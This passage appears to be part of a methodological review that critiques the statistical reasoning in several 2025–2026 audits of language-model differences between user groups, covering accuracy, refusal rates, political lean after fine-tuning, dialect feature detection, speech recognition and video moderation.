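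*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) studied writing style instead, by rewriting benchmark questions in the styles of different personas. It found that the persona's education level and native language were strongly related to accuracy on two reading comprehension benchmarks. Accuracy varied by 9 points across 100 base personas. Chance alone would produce a range that wide if each persona's accuracy had a standard error of 1.8 points, as it would with 80% accuracy on 500 questions.

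Chance is probably not the main explanation, though. On one of the reading benchmarks, the personas that did badly with one model also tended to do badly with others (correlation 0.84). But this agreement can't show that the persona's background is responsible, because all the models read the same rewritten questions and an unclear rewrite would lower every model's accuracy.

A study can also report an interval for every group without reporting a shift in accuracy. Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025), in *Robust or Suggestible?*, asked two models whether a cancer patient would suffer a particular side effect. They used 1,000 real reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, 25 descriptions of the patient and three user roles. GPT-4o, acting as a general practitioner, was right 76.3% of the time when the patient was homeless and 51.8% when the patient owned a home. The difference is at least nine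 standard errors, however much the correct answers for the two descriptions overlap, so it is not due to chance.

The meaning of the difference is less clear. The prompt stated that the answer without a description was "Yes" and asked the model to reconsider in light of the description, but Liu and colleagues never ran the models without one. Every case came from a report of a side effect that had occurred, so "Yes" was always correct, and the accuracy is how often the model kept that answer. We can't tell from the data whether homelessness raised accuracy or home ownership lowered it, or whether either would matter in a prompt that didn't ask the model to reconsider.

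The p-values in the same study are for differences between the three roles, not between the descriptions. For the smaller model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, four of 25 were below 0.05, and the smallest was 0.004. None remains significant after a Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction. A paired test might detect more differences, because all three roles received the same cases.

*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) corrected for a much larger family of comparisons. It studied how four models adapt explanations of maths and science problems to descriptions of Indian and American students. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 209 of its 928 comparisons remained significant, and on average at most about ten of those should be false positives. Because the study measured the level of the explanations, such as their school grade, it can show that models simplify them for some students but not that the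 answers are less accurate.

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) summarizes this literature as consistently finding differences between users. The work it cites covers accuracy, values, safety and practical decisions. This is good evidence that such differences exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are, because a list of positive findings leaves out comparisons that found nothing.

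### Audits of other differences between groups

In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) measured how often 14 models refused requests to write hateful text about 16 minority groups. They used about 2,000 requests per group in each language, English and Portuguese. For every model and group, they computed the difference between the group's refusal rate and the model's average, with a bootstrap interval from 1,000 redraws.

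The samples are large and nearly equal, which keeps every interval within about 2.5 points of the estimate. Differences of 10 to 20 points are therefore real differences in how the models responded to these requests. But about 31% of the English intervals and 33% of the Portuguese ones cross zero. Brito and colleagues also report that no difference changed sign in any redraw, which can hardly be true as well, because if a percentile interval from 1,000 redraws crosses zero, roughly 25 or more of the redraws have the opposite sign. The claim that the whole ranking of groups is stable is too strong, and a reader can rely only on the large differences.

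Brito and colleagues also found that larger models treat groups less equally. The standard deviation of refusal rates between groups was 0.4 percentage points for a small Qwen model that refused 2% of requests, and 6.2 points for a larger one that refused 16%. With 2,000 requests per group, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.3 points in the small model and 0.8 in the larger one. The larger model's refusal rate therefore clearly differs between groups, but the small model's may not.

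Brito and colleagues built each group's requests from hateful statements about that group, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the group from the effect of the requests, and some sets may have been easier to recognize as hateful. Because each group is measured against the average, strong protection for one group also makes the others look worse. The three models that judged the responses agreed with human labels 90.5% of the time. The intervals don't account for the judges' errors, which could distort the comparison if they are more common for some groups.

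Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used a paired design for a different question. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of slanted but defensible answers, for example about economics, and measured whether its answers on unrelated topics moved left or right. Another model scored the political lean of each answer. For each prompt, they averaged the scores of several answers and subtracted the original model's average. They then resampled the prompts to get a confidence interval for the shift, and counted the shift as significant if the interval excluded zero.

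This handles both the repeated answers and the pairing correctly. Graham and colleagues also repeated the scoring with three other judge models, two of them from other companies, and the results correlated with the original ones at 0.98 or more. Training on balanced economics answers also moved the model to the right, so part of the shift from right-leaning data comes from training on any economics answers, whatever their slant. A parallel experiment with food safety advice used 46 prompts about hobbies and games as a negative control. Scores on these prompts should not have changed, but they moved by 0.27 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1 after training on pseudoscientific content or tone. Some of the change in that experiment is therefore a general change of style rather than a change in beliefs about health.

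The intervals account for variation in the choice of prompts but not in training. Only one model was trained on each set of answers, and a second training run might have produced a shift of a different size. Some categories also have only ten prompts, which can make percentile intervals too narrow. That matters little for the largest shifts but could change the conclusions about borderline ones. Graham and colleagues score political lean rather than accuracy, so their main results can't show whether any user gets worse answers.

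De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, took the most care over multiple comparisons. They tested whether models could detect five grammatical features of African American English in 100 excerpts from recorded interviews. They named five contrasts in advance, used the same bootstrap resamples of the excerpts for every model, and gave each contrast a 99% interval, which is the Bonferroni correction for five comparisons at an overall 95% level. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering raised its F1 by 0.219, with an interval from 0.147 to 0.307.

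The study also has a real example of overlapping intervals that hide a difference. With reasoning on, the model's F1 was 0.84 with instructions that another model drafted and the researchers edited, and 0.91 with instructions that Gemini wrote itself. The separate 95% intervals, 0.78 to 0.89 and 0.86 to 0.94, overlap, but the paired interval for the gain, 0.011 to 0.120, excludes zero even after the correction.

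That gain still needs a test on new excerpts. De Timmerman and colleagues asked the models to write stricter instructions because the first ones had produced too many false positives, apparently on the same 100 excerpts. Fixing the contrasts in advance doesn't protect against tuning the instructions to the test data. Excerpts from the same interview also share speakers, as the paper notes, so resampling whole interviews would be safer. One linguist labelled the features, and the study had no comparable excerpts in Mainstream American English as a baseline. It can show which model recognizes these features best, but not whether speakers of African American English get worse results than other users.

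Checking whether intervals overlap does less harm when the groups contain different people. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared speech recognition errors between ethnic groups and found that the intervals for Black and white speakers did not overlap for eight of nine models, which is enough to establish a difference when the samples are separate. For the ninth model, Whisper-large-v3, the error rates were 10.25% and 9.42%. The published intervals imply that this gap of 0.8 points has an interval of about −0.5 to +2.2, so the overlap doesn't show that the model serves both groups equally well. The study redrew individual recordings. If speakers contributed several recordings each, redrawing speakers would give wider intervals.

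An audit can be uninformative if one group is too small, however large the total sample is. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, used 790 clips to audit a system that flags harmful TikTok videos. The largest difference was in how often the system wrongly flagged safe clips. It flagged 2 of the 12 safe clips whose language the software couldn't identify (16.67%) and 4 of the 46 safe English clips (8.70%), a gap of 7.97 points. With one fewer mistake in the group of 12, the gap would have disappeared.

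Subasi and Chudziak decided in advance to count a gap only if it was at least 5 points and significant after Holm's correction. This gap was large enough but not significant, with a p-value of 0.59. They calculated that their power to detect a difference of this size was about 11%, and that 80% power would require a gap of roughly 36 to 41 points. They therefore reported the gap as undetectable instead of concluding that the system was fair, which is correct given only 58 clips.

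The results were clearer for an earlier stage of the same system, where every clip contributed to the comparison. The system keeps only a fixed amount of each clip's text, and the median share kept was 57.4% for Vietnamese clips and 76.2% for English ones. The p-value was 0.014, or 0.042 after correcting for the four tests at that stage. Correcting for the six tests of flagging decisions as well would have raised it to 0.126. Treating the stages as separate questions is defensible, but this finding is statistically significant only with that choice. The finding that Vietnamese text takes up more of the limit per character (p = 0.0003) remains significant with either correction. Neither finding shows that Vietnamese clips get worse decisions. To test that, Subasi and Chudziak would have to retrain the system with a higher text limit and see whether its decisions changed, preferably on a test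 set with many more safe clips in each language.
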